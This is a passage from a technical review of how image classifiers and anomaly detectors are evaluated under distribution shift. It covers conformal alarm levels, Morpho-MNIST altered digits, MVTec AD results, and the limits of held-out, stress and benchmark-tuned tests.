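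A user can also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m new inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q, again on average over calibration sets. A proof was necessary because the p-values are not independent. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, they all use the same calibration examples, so an unlucky set makes them all too low.

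The procedure also needs many calibration examples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are abnormal and q is 10%. To flag ten inputs, the procedure needs the tenth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.1 × 10/1,000 = 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration examples. With only 100, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 inputs have that p-value.

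### When the normal inputs shift

All these guarantees assume that new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) makes this part of the definition of a true inlier. If the calibration digits all have thin strokes, a good digit written with a thick pen is not an inlier by this definition. The user would call an alarm about that digit false, but the guarantee doesn't cover such alarms.

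*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) gives an extreme example with photographs of bottles from MVTec AD. The detector compares the features of each patch of a photograph with those of the most similar patch from normal photographs. The alarm level was set for a 5% false alarm rate on clean photographs of normal bottles. Adding random noise to photographs of normal bottles raised the false alarm rate to 100%. When photographs of both normal and defective bottles had noise, the AUROC was still 0.73, so the scores still held some information about which bottles were defective, even though the alarm level set on clean photographs was useless.

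One remedy is to include harmlessly changed examples in the calibration set. The guarantee then holds for the mixture as a whole, but not for each group. For example, if a fifth of the calibration digits are thick, an overall false alarm rate of 5% could mean 25% for thick digits and none for the rest. A program can measure stroke thickness, so for digits it would be better to set a separate alarm level for each range of thickness, although this doesn't help with changes that nobody anticipated.

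The user could also test whether a whole batch of inputs has shifted by combining their p-values. Fisher's method is a standard way to do this, but it assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20%. They provide a correction, but even a correct test would only show that the inputs have changed, not whether the change is harmless.

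### Ignoring a change or detecting it

Another remedy is to make the score itself insensitive to harmless changes. Muhamath tried a filter that splits the differences between a photograph and its nearest normal patches into a part that many patches share and a part concentrated in a few. Only the second part counts towards the score. The idea is that noise affects the whole picture, while a defect is usually in one place.

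On the noisy bottles, the filter brought the false alarm rate back to 5%, although Muhamath had used the bottle images to choose its settings. On clean photographs of four other products, it lowered the average AUROC from 0.989 to 0.913. Real defects can also affect many patches similarly, and the filter removes that evidence along with the noise. On photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes in lighting and viewpoint, the filter raised the overall AUROC from 0.678 to 0.729 but lowered it from 0.889 to 0.780 for one of the four types of defect.

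A model that ignores changes of shape may generalise well and still be a poor detector. Tonnaer (2023), in *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*, uses poor detection as evidence of good generalisation. Tonnaer trained variational autoencoders on images of simple shapes, leaving out certain combinations of properties. In one experiment, the training images showed squares in only one half of the picture and other shapes in both halves.

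The abnormality score came from the model's estimate of each image's likelihood. The AUROC measured how well this score separated the left-out images from the training images. Tonnaer treats 0.5 as the best possible result and writes that "bad OOD [out-of-distribution] detection indicates good generalisation".

An AUROC of 0.5 is a good result only if the left-out images should count as normal. Tonnaer says they should, because the same underlying mechanisms produce them. For example, a square that has moved is still a square. If the left-out images were fractured digits and the user wanted to find fractures, the same score would mean the detector had failed completely.

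Even when the new combinations are normal, an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the model represents them well, because a model that gave every image the same score would also get 0.5. The redrawn images are therefore an important check. In the experiment with squares, Tonnaer found that the model put the unfamiliar squares in the right place but drew them as other shapes.

The evaluator also needs abnormal images, such as squares with a missing corner, to check that the model still detects them. Elsewhere in the thesis, Tonnaer discusses anomaly detection and warns against models so general that they also represent abnormal inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 for new normal combinations is a good result if the AUROC for real abnormalities stays high.

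Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that the loss of information is unavoidable for a classifier trained on labelled data from a single domain (one kind of source). By their proof, the classifier's features keep nothing specific to that domain, so a detector based on them can't detect inputs from another one. The proof assumes that training keeps only what is useful for predicting the label, but real networks may keep more. For example, Castro and colleagues trained a digit classifier only on thin digits, and its uncertainty still detected thick ones somewhat better than chance.

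### Damaged digits with thicker and slanted strokes

In *Image-level Harmonization of Multi-Site Data using Image-and-Spatial Transformer Networks*, Robinson, Dou and colleagues (2020) combined harmless and abnormal changes in Morpho-MNIST. They trained a small convolutional classifier to label digits as healthy, fractured or swollen, using only upright digits with strokes 2.5 px thick. The test digits had the same three conditions, but with 5 px strokes, a slant of 20 to 25 degrees, or both.

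Robinson and colleagues then trained a second network to make the training digits look like the new ones, using new digits without labels, and retrained the classifier on the results. This second network could change the appearance of a digit, such as its stroke thickness, or move, rotate, scale and shear it. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test digits | Original classifier | Retrained, appearance changes | Retrained, movement and shear |
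|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, upright | 41.2 | 83.3 | 68.9 |
| Thin, slanted | 45.7 | 83.3 | 93.0 |
| Thick, slanted | 32.8 | 84.6 | 64.8 |

If the three conditions are equally common, guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, so the original classifier did about as well as guessing on digits that were both thick and slanted. The retrained classifiers show that the damage was still recognisable in most of these images.

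The classifier may have learned an absolute thickness, which would explain the result on the thick digits. With Castro and colleagues' settings, a swelling on a 2.5 px stroke is about 4.3 px thick, which is thinner than a normal stroke in the thick set. A classifier that had learned to call anything above 4 px swollen would have done well in training and then called every thick digit swollen. Overall accuracy can't confirm this because it combines false alarms on healthy digits with missed or confused damage, which a table of predicted against true conditions would separate.

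Retraining requires images with the new thickness or slant, so it helps after a shift has occurred, not before.

### Detectors under new lighting and backgrounds

Detectors trained only on normal examples have similar trouble. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, tested RD4AD, in which one network learns to reproduce the features that a fixed network computes from normal images. The score is high where it fails to reproduce them. They also built a more robust version, GNL, which learns to give a normal image and harmlessly altered copies of it similar features. At test time, GNL also adjusts the features of each new image towards those of a normal training image. The AUROCs were:

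| Test images | RD4AD | GNL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.989 | 0.969 |
| Digits with coloured patches | 0.581 | 0.709 |
| MVTec AD products | 0.986 | 0.980 |
| Products, changed brightness | 0.965 | 0.974 |
| Products, changed contrast | 0.941 | 0.975 |
| Products, blurred | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Products, noisy | 0.901 | 0.941 |

For the digits, one class was normal and the other nine were abnormal. With the coloured patches, RD4AD could barely tell normal from abnormal, and GNL recovered only part of that ability. GNL's robustness came with slightly worse results on unchanged images, but its advantage was larger under severe changes. At the two highest levels of contrast change, its AUROC was still about 0.90, while the competing methods had lost 30 to 35 points.

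*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that RD4AD tends to mark the whole object or background as abnormal when brightness or contrast changes. The harmless change raises the score everywhere, so a small defect no longer stands out.

Cao and colleagues left shears and shifts out of the changes used to train GNL because these could turn a normal product into an abnormal one. A screw that looks sheared is probably bent, whereas a sheared 3 is still a 3. Training a detector to ignore a change and testing it on that change both require deciding whether the changed object still counts as normal.

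Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, gave ten kinds of object in MVTec AD new, textured backgrounds. The objects and their defects stayed the same. The average scores of six detectors, in per cent, were:

| Detector | Original backgrounds | New backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
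| U-Flow | 98.1 | 96.3 | 1.8 |
| PaDiM | 96.9 | 88.3 | 8.6 |
| PatchCore | 98.2 | 89.1 | 9.1 |
| FRE | 97.3 | 80.8 | 16.5 |
| RD4AD | 97.4 | 80.9 | 16.5 |
| MMR | 97.2 | 80.5 | 16.7 |

The gap between the best and worst detectors grew from 1.3 points on the original photographs to almost 16 on the new ones, and PaDiM moved from last place to third. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe the new collection as a drop-in replacement with the same division into training and test images, so the detectors probably trained on varied backgrounds too. If so, the drops show how hard it is to learn what is normal when backgrounds vary, not how detectors respond to unfamiliar backgrounds.

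Their remedy is to ignore everything outside the object. They did not use it for transistors, because it can hide defects in the arrangement of parts. If a transistor is missing, for example, the evidence is an empty space, which the program may treat as background.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 images of eight inspection tasks, including real changes in lighting. The best methods tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defect a detector marks and gives small and large defects equal weight.

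*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports newer results on this collection separately for each lighting condition. INP-Former picks out typical normal features, called prototypes, from the image itself and uses them to reconstruct only the image's normal content. According to *SuperADD* (2026), the strongest entries in the previous year's competition on these images were largely based on it. In one changed lighting condition, a version with six prototypes lost 1.7 points of AUROC at identifying defective images, while a version with one prototype lost 5.1. But the six-prototype version lost more at marking the defects, 9.3 points of AU-PRO compared with 4.3.

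The same reversal occurred in another lighting condition, so neither version is more robust in every condition. The comparison uses one training run of each version, and a lighting condition with the same name can involve different changes for different products. *Reproducing INP-Former* also computes the scores separately within each condition, so they don't show whether an alarm level chosen under regular lighting would still work under the others.

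### A test with both kinds of change

A more complete test would fix the alarm level in advance and apply it to normal, harmlessly changed and abnormal inputs. It would also include inputs that are both harmlessly changed and abnormal, since a detector might detect a fracture in a thin stroke but not in a thick one. *VID-AD* (2026) uses a similar design for photographs, varying the capture conditions but not the property that makes an object normal or abnormal.

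With Morpho-MNIST, an evaluator could train a detector on ordinary digits, set the alarm level on other ordinary digits, and make four versions of each test digit. These invented results show how three detectors might differ:

| Share flagged (%) | Unaltered | Thickened | Fractured | Thickened and fractured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| Detector B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Detector C | 5 | 8 | 85 | 80 |

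Detector A reacts to any change, and detector B reacts to hardly any. The user wants detector C, although A would look better in a test with only unaltered and fractured digits, and B would look best in a test of harmless changes alone. *VID-AD* reports on a real detector somewhat like B. UniVAD's AUROC varied by only 0.033 across capture conditions, but UniVAD was never very accurate.

The program should thicken the digit before fracturing it, because thickening it afterwards would close a 1.5 px cut in any stroke more than 1.5 px thick. Swellings need different settings on thickened digits, because swellings made with the standard settings hardly show on very thick strokes.

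To test an unexpected change, the evaluator should keep the thickened digits out of both training and calibration. All four versions should go through the same resizing. With 1,000 digits in each group, a measured false alarm rate of 5% has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 percentage points. Repeating the test at several degrees of thickening would show where false alarms begin to rise.

Other harmless changes need the same care with labels. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tests detectors on images altered in seven ways, including rotation, cropping and changes of perspective. Cropping could remove the defect from the picture, which would make the label "abnormal" wrong.

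Separate rates also let users calculate how many alarms to expect from their own mixture of inputs, and how many of those will be correct. Suppose that out of 10,000 digits, 7,900 are unaltered, 2,000 are thick but intact, and 100 are fractured. Detector A would raise 395 + 1,800 + 95 = 2,290 alarms, of which about 4% would be correct. Detector C would raise 395 + 160 + 85 = 640 alarms, of which about 13% would be correct. Most of C's false alarms come from unaltered digits, so its user should raise the alarm level before trying to make the detector more robust to thickness.

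## What a held-out test shows and what an altered-shape test shows

Predicting a model's overall performance from separate results for thickened and fractured digits requires an estimate of how common each kind of digit is. A held-out test needs no such estimate, because its examples already come in the proportions their source produces. Its result therefore directly estimates performance on new examples, but only those from the same source.

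### The guarantee of a held-out test

Let a be a model's true accuracy on inputs from some source, and â its measured accuracy on n independent examples from that source. Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 examples, t is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% confidence. The margin shrinks slowly, from 4.3 points with 1,000 examples to 0.7 with 40,000. The usual interval is narrower for very accurate models (±0.2 points at a 1% error rate with 10,000 examples), but Hoeffding's bound holds for any accuracy and sample size.

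Testing many models on the same examples widens the margin only a little. The formula covers k models at once if 40k replaces 40, which gives a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models on 10,000 examples. But the models have to be fixed before anyone sees their scores, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a developer keeps adjusting a model until its test score improves.

The guarantee also fails if later inputs come from a different source. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes theoretical bounds meant to extend it to such inputs. Under these bounds, a model's accuracies on two distributions can differ by at most the distance between the distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. These bounds are of little use for altered shapes. Two-thirds of the digits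 in LOCAL are swollen or fractured, and such digits hardly ever occur in PLAIN, so the distance is about 0.67. The bound therefore allows a drop of up to 67 points, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 3.6.

Even when new data come from the same source as the test set, a held-out test measures only average accuracy. If one digit in 10,000 has a badly broken stroke, a test set of 10,000 digits has a 37% chance of containing no such digit, and a model that misreads every such digit loses only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

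### An average that depends on the evaluator

Hoeffding's bound also works for altered digits if a program draws them at random. With 10,000 independent ones, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 points of the model's accuracy on everything the program could produce. The trouble is that nobody meets that population outside the test. If a share wₖ of the test inputs has change k, and the model's accuracy on them is aₖ, the overall accuracy is

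w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ,

and the evaluator chose the weights.

How a test weights different kinds of examples can affect its results considerably. Zhao and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on photographs with six kinds of unusual condition. Its average accuracy is 67.9% if every condition counts equally and 64.9% if every photograph does, because 42% of the photographs show partly hidden objects, the condition on which it was least accurate. In LOCAL, the share of altered digits determines whether nearest neighbours or the convolutional network ranks first.

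In return for giving up a natural population, the evaluator can learn why a model fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call tests on specially designed inputs stress tests and describe these kinds:

- A stratified evaluation divides ordinary test examples by some property and compares the results, as when Castro and colleagues grouped digits by thickness.
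- A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a changed distribution, such as LOCAL.
- A contrastive evaluation is a paired comparison of an example with altered copies of it.

Contrastive evaluations give the best evidence about what causes a change in a model's output, because an example and its altered copy differ only in what the program changed. But a single operation can change more than one property. Thickening a shape, for example, also adds ink, so the comparison alone can't show whether the thickness or the amount of ink caused the change.

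The evaluator can also vary the severity, as Widmer and colleagues do with the magnitude and scale of their deformations, and can produce thousands of examples of a change too rare to collect. But the error rate on a rare change needs to be weighted by how often the change occurs. The convolutional network misread about 6.5% of the altered digits in LOCAL. If only one digit in 1,000 had such damage, damaged digits would account for 6 or 7 errors per 100,000 digits, compared with about 1,050 from undamaged ones. The test would then matter mainly if mistakes on damaged digits were much more serious.

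### Models that are equal until the inputs change

A held-out test gives no basis for choosing between models that do equally well on it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out performance. This matters when the models behave differently on other inputs, as they often do.

They illustrate the problem with an epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection. A growth rate of 0.3 per day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days, so data from the first weeks can't distinguish the two. But the epidemic peaks with 23% of the population infected at once under the first pair of values and 40% under the second.

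Image classifiers show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images. The corrupted images below have the highest of five severities, and the figures after ± are standard deviations between copies:

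| Test images | ResNet-50 (% correct) | BiT (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The random choice of test images can't explain this, since it accounts for only about 0.2 points with 50,000 images. The variation was much smaller on ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, so severe artificial corruptions may exaggerate how much the seed matters in practice.

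In an example closer to practical use, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from retina scans, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on these images than on the ordinary test images. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggests that the small number doesn't account for the difference (p = 0.007).

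None of these tests used fractures or swellings, but they make it even less certain which of Castro and colleagues' top two classifiers is better on altered digits, because that ranking is based on a single training run of the convolutional network.

### When the two accuracies rise together

Held-out accuracy is nevertheless often a very good guide to accuracy on shifted inputs. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on shifted images. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

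| Training images | Shifted test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | A newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR10 | Random noise | 0.44 |
| CIFAR10 | Noise that varies like real photographs | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 0.984 |

The lines are straight only after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy to the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

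Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which such a line has to appear. Inputs from two classes are normally distributed around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, the number inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% (from 2 to 1.4 on the probit scale), and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8% (from 1 to 0.7).

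The shift can also move the two class centres slightly in a random direction. In many dimensions, such a direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the move barely affects accuracy. But if someone who knows the classifier chooses the direction, the relation can fail to hold. The same is true if an evaluator searches each digit for the swelling that most harms the classifier's prediction, so held-out accuracy is a much less reliable guide in that case than when swellings are placed at random.

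This theory also suggests why random noise is an exception. Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and hardly at all in others, while random noise adds the same variation in every direction. A fracture probably changes digits in directions in which ordinary handwriting varies little, so it may be more like noise than fog. Four classifiers are too few to tell, although nearest neighbours' lead on altered digits already departs from the pattern.

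The near-perfect lines can be consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' results. Suppose the shifted accuracies of a thousand models have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random seed alone produces a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The line can then have an R² of 1 − (2.4/20)², or about 0.99. Held-out accuracy would separate good models from bad ones almost perfectly, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between two models with the same held-out score.

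Medical images provide a more serious exception. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumour tissue in slides from several hospitals and tested them on slides from a new one. Networks with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it.

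### When better becomes worse

Later work found cases in which the relation is negative. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) built a test set of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs on which models that are more accurate on CIFAR10 do worse. For many standard models, an improvement from 60% to 80% on ordinary CIFAR10 went with a loss of about 20 points on these photographs. The researchers selected the photographs for this purpose, so the result shows that the relation can reverse on natural images, but not that it often does.

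*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects further cases from published results, including some that the original researchers had not pointed out. It attributes the reversals to severe shifts, under which a feature that helped on the training distribution becomes misleading. Under milder shifts, the correlation tends to stay positive. If this is right, classifiers that do better on the held-out test could also do better when the same digits are slightly fractured, but worse when they are severely fractured.

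Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) coloured MNIST digits to relate colour weakly to class, and gave some training digits wrong labels. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker relation between colour and class. Models with higher accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution also did better on these test digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. On satellite images, stopping training before the models memorised the wrong labels restored the positive correlation between the two accuracies.

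Two papers from 2025 question what the straight lines mean. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that popular test sets produce such lines because they leave out the harmful shifts, which involve spurious correlations that hold in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an account of the paper, gives the example of a model that has learned to label any animal on green grass a cow. If nearly all the cows in the shifted photographs also stand on grass, this rule still raises accuracy there.

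Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that a line can hide the failures even when the test set contains them. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| | Held-out (%) | Shifted group 1 (%) | Shifted group 2 (%) | Both groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 90 | 85 | 70 | 77.5 |

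The two groups are equally large, so Model B is worse on half of the shifted images, even though it is better on the held-out images and on the shifted images as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that searches real test sets for groups like the second, and it found some that made up more than half of the shifted images.

A search through enough groups will find some apparent reversals by chance. The result is more convincing for large groups and for those whose members share something recognisable, as the paper says its groups do. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a practical case in which some of the models that were best at reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was good.

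The newer work narrows Miller and colleagues' finding more than it overturns it. The linear relationship they found between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift holds for the shifts they measured, but it is weak evidence about other shifts, or about any subset of the images within the same shift. Before using held-out accuracy in place of a test on fractured digits, an evaluator would have to test many classifiers on those digits to see whether the relationship holds there too.

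### Artificial changes and natural ones

An altered-shape test helps predict performance in practice only if artificial changes affect models somewhat as real ones do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether they do for 204 ImageNet models. They first separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. Suppose, as in their example, that one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate under the shift, but only because it started higher.

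Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ = shifted accuracy − accuracy expected from the held-out score,

where the expected accuracy comes from the line that ordinary models follow. If ordinary models with 80% held-out accuracy usually have 68% on the shifted images, a model with 75% has an effective robustness of 7 points.

Models that were robust to artificial noise, blur and similar damage were not much more robust to the natural shift in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the ImageNet test set. The correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was only 0.24. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a model, was −0.05.

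ImageNetV2 makes this comparison difficult because held-out accuracy already predicts accuracy on it almost perfectly, leaving little effective robustness for any artificial test to predict. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts they tried, including videos and objects in unusual settings.

Robustness to blur and to changes in brightness correlated more strongly with robustness to new collections of photographs than average robustness across all the changes did. But models trained on blurred or brightened images improved little on those collections, so the correlation doesn't mean that one kind of robustness produces the other.

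Hendrycks and colleagues obtained a more favourable result at about the same time, with a training method that distorts images in many ways. They tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues found that combining this method with another gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. So training on artificial changes can help with a natural shift, perhaps when both weaken the usual link between an object and its texture.

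A model can gain effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data. On video frames, models trained against adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same networks with ordinary training. Their effective robustness was still positive because their held-out accuracy had fallen so far that it predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted frames.

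The natural test sets also have weaknesses. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the kinds of image in standard collections for testing generalisation are not well separated. The paper suggests that these collections are too easy for large models, possibly because the models were trained on the same images. If so, a weak correlation between an artificial test and a natural one may partly reflect problems with the natural test.

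### Photographs with one unusual factor

Taori and colleagues' artificial changes mostly affect image quality rather than shape. OOD-CV-v2 allows a closer check because it sorts photographs by what is unusual about them. To build this collection, Zhao and colleagues searched the web for pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and cars, and removed any that were unusual in more than one way. They also chose training photographs whose shapes did not overlap with those in the shape test.

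The accuracies of ResNet-50, with ordinary training and with three kinds of artificially changed training images, were:

| Test photographs | Ordinary training (%) | Style transfer (%) | AugMix (%) | PixMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 83.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| Unusual shape | 68.7 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Unusual pose | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Unusual texture | 67.6 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 67.9 |
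| Unusual surroundings | 65.1 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Unusual weather | 71.5 | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Partly hidden | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

Style transfer redraws the training images in different styles, AugMix blends each image with distorted copies of itself, and PixMix blends it with other, highly patterned pictures. PixMix raised accuracy in unusual weather by 4.1 points but on unusual shapes by only 0.3, about as much as results vary between training runs. It also raised held-out accuracy by 1.4 points, so the accuracy gap between ordinary and unusual shapes grew.

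Zhao and colleagues conclude that changing the appearance of training images helps with unusual appearance but not with unusual geometry. Their classification results support this, but it doesn't always hold in object detection, where the model also has to locate the object. PixMix, one such method, raised the detection score on unusual shapes from 34.9% to 37.4%.

The drop from 83.9% to 68.7% may not be entirely due to shape. Chairs make up 26% of the unusual-shape photographs but only 8% of the held-out ones, while trains make up 5% of the unusual-shape photographs and 22% of the held-out ones. If chairs are harder to recognise than trains, overall accuracy would fall even if the shapes were ordinary. Averaging the accuracies of the ten classes would remove this effect. The cause of a failure is also less certain than with altered digits, because the same chair can't be photographed with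 and without an unusual shape to make a matched pair.

Zhao and colleagues used real photographs for the other changes, but they made the images of partly hidden objects by pasting animals, plants and people over the objects. The bottom row of the table therefore describes an artificial change.

They also tested combinations. An unusual shape lowered accuracy by 15.2 points and unusual surroundings lowered it by 18.8. If the two drops simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 49.9%, but it was 44.0%. In all four combinations that included an unusual shape, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower than adding the separate drops would give. A test that changes one thing at a time can therefore overestimate accuracy when several things change at once, although the photographs with combined changes may also have been harder in other ways.

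OOD-CV-v2 doesn't show whether artificial changes of shape predict failures on real unusual shapes, because none of the training methods mainly alters shape. To find out, an evaluator could warp the held-out photographs by increasing amounts and measure the effective robustness of a few dozen classifiers at each severity. If the warps are a good substitute for real unusual shapes, the classifiers with the highest effective robustness on one should also have the highest on the other. For digits, the comparison would need real broken strokes, such as those from worn-out pens.

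### Training on the changes in the test

An altered-shape test loses much of its value as a test of the unexpected if the model trained on the same changes. Suppose a developer adds swollen digits to the training data, made with the same program and settings as those in the test. The test then becomes a held-out test of how well the model reads swellings from that program. It can be a good one, but the score is little evidence of how the model would handle a fractured digit.

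A pretrained model may already have seen shapes like those in the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of generalising to unseen conditions doesn't address pretraining. For OOD-CV-v2, Zhao and colleagues removed training photographs that resembled the test images, but the classifiers had already learned from ImageNet, which may well contain oddly shaped chairs. The measured drop in performance could therefore be smaller than it would be for shapes new to the network.

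Testing on new random placements of a swelling only ensures that the model hasn't memorised the test images. The model may still have learned how the program used to create the swellings makes them, so an evaluator should record every change used in training, including pretraining where possible, and report results on familiar and unfamiliar changes separately.

### Tuning to a published test

A model can become too well adapted to a test even if its training data contains no altered images, because developers often train many versions and keep the one with the best score. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 19.7% on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed, choosing the best of the 50 should give a score about 5.4 points above the average, or roughly 25%.

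Someone who published only that copy would seem to have a better training method, although only the seed had changed. The copy would still be more accurate on pixelated images. But D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on one kind of corruption and its accuracy on another, so there would be no reason to expect it to do better on blurred images.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for handling unfamiliar conditions is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. When they compared nine methods on seven image collections under the same conditions, careful ordinary training did as well as the best of the special methods. Some previously reported gains may have come from differences in how researchers selected and tuned their models.

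Evaluators can hold back a second test to check results from the first. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) does this for language-model failures such as making up facts. Its second test has to involve the same mechanism of failure, because a remedy for one mechanism may not work for another. It also has to use a different kind of material or new situations, so that a method can't succeed by memorising the first test.

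For fractures, the mechanism is a break in the stroke. Developers could tune their models on the three straight cuts of Morpho-MNIST, and the evaluator could then test the final model on wider, slanting or ragged cuts. Mirror-image digits would be a less informative test here, because a failure would not show whether the model had learned to handle broken strokes. The evaluator should use the test on new cuts sparingly, because tuning to its results would eventually make it unreliable too.

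### Which test to use

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| How often will the model be wrong on more inputs from the same source? | Held-out test |
| How often will it be wrong at a new hospital? | Held-out test on examples from that hospital |
| Does a fracture cause errors? | Each digit compared with its fractured copy |
| How much swelling can the model tolerate? | Altered shapes at several severities |
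| How does it handle damage that is too rare to collect? | Artificial damage, checked against the few real cases |
| Which of two models with equal held-out scores copes better with a given change? | Altered shapes, with several training runs of each model |
| Can it handle changes that its developers did not prepare for? | Kinds of change kept out of training and tuning, which can give only a partial answer |
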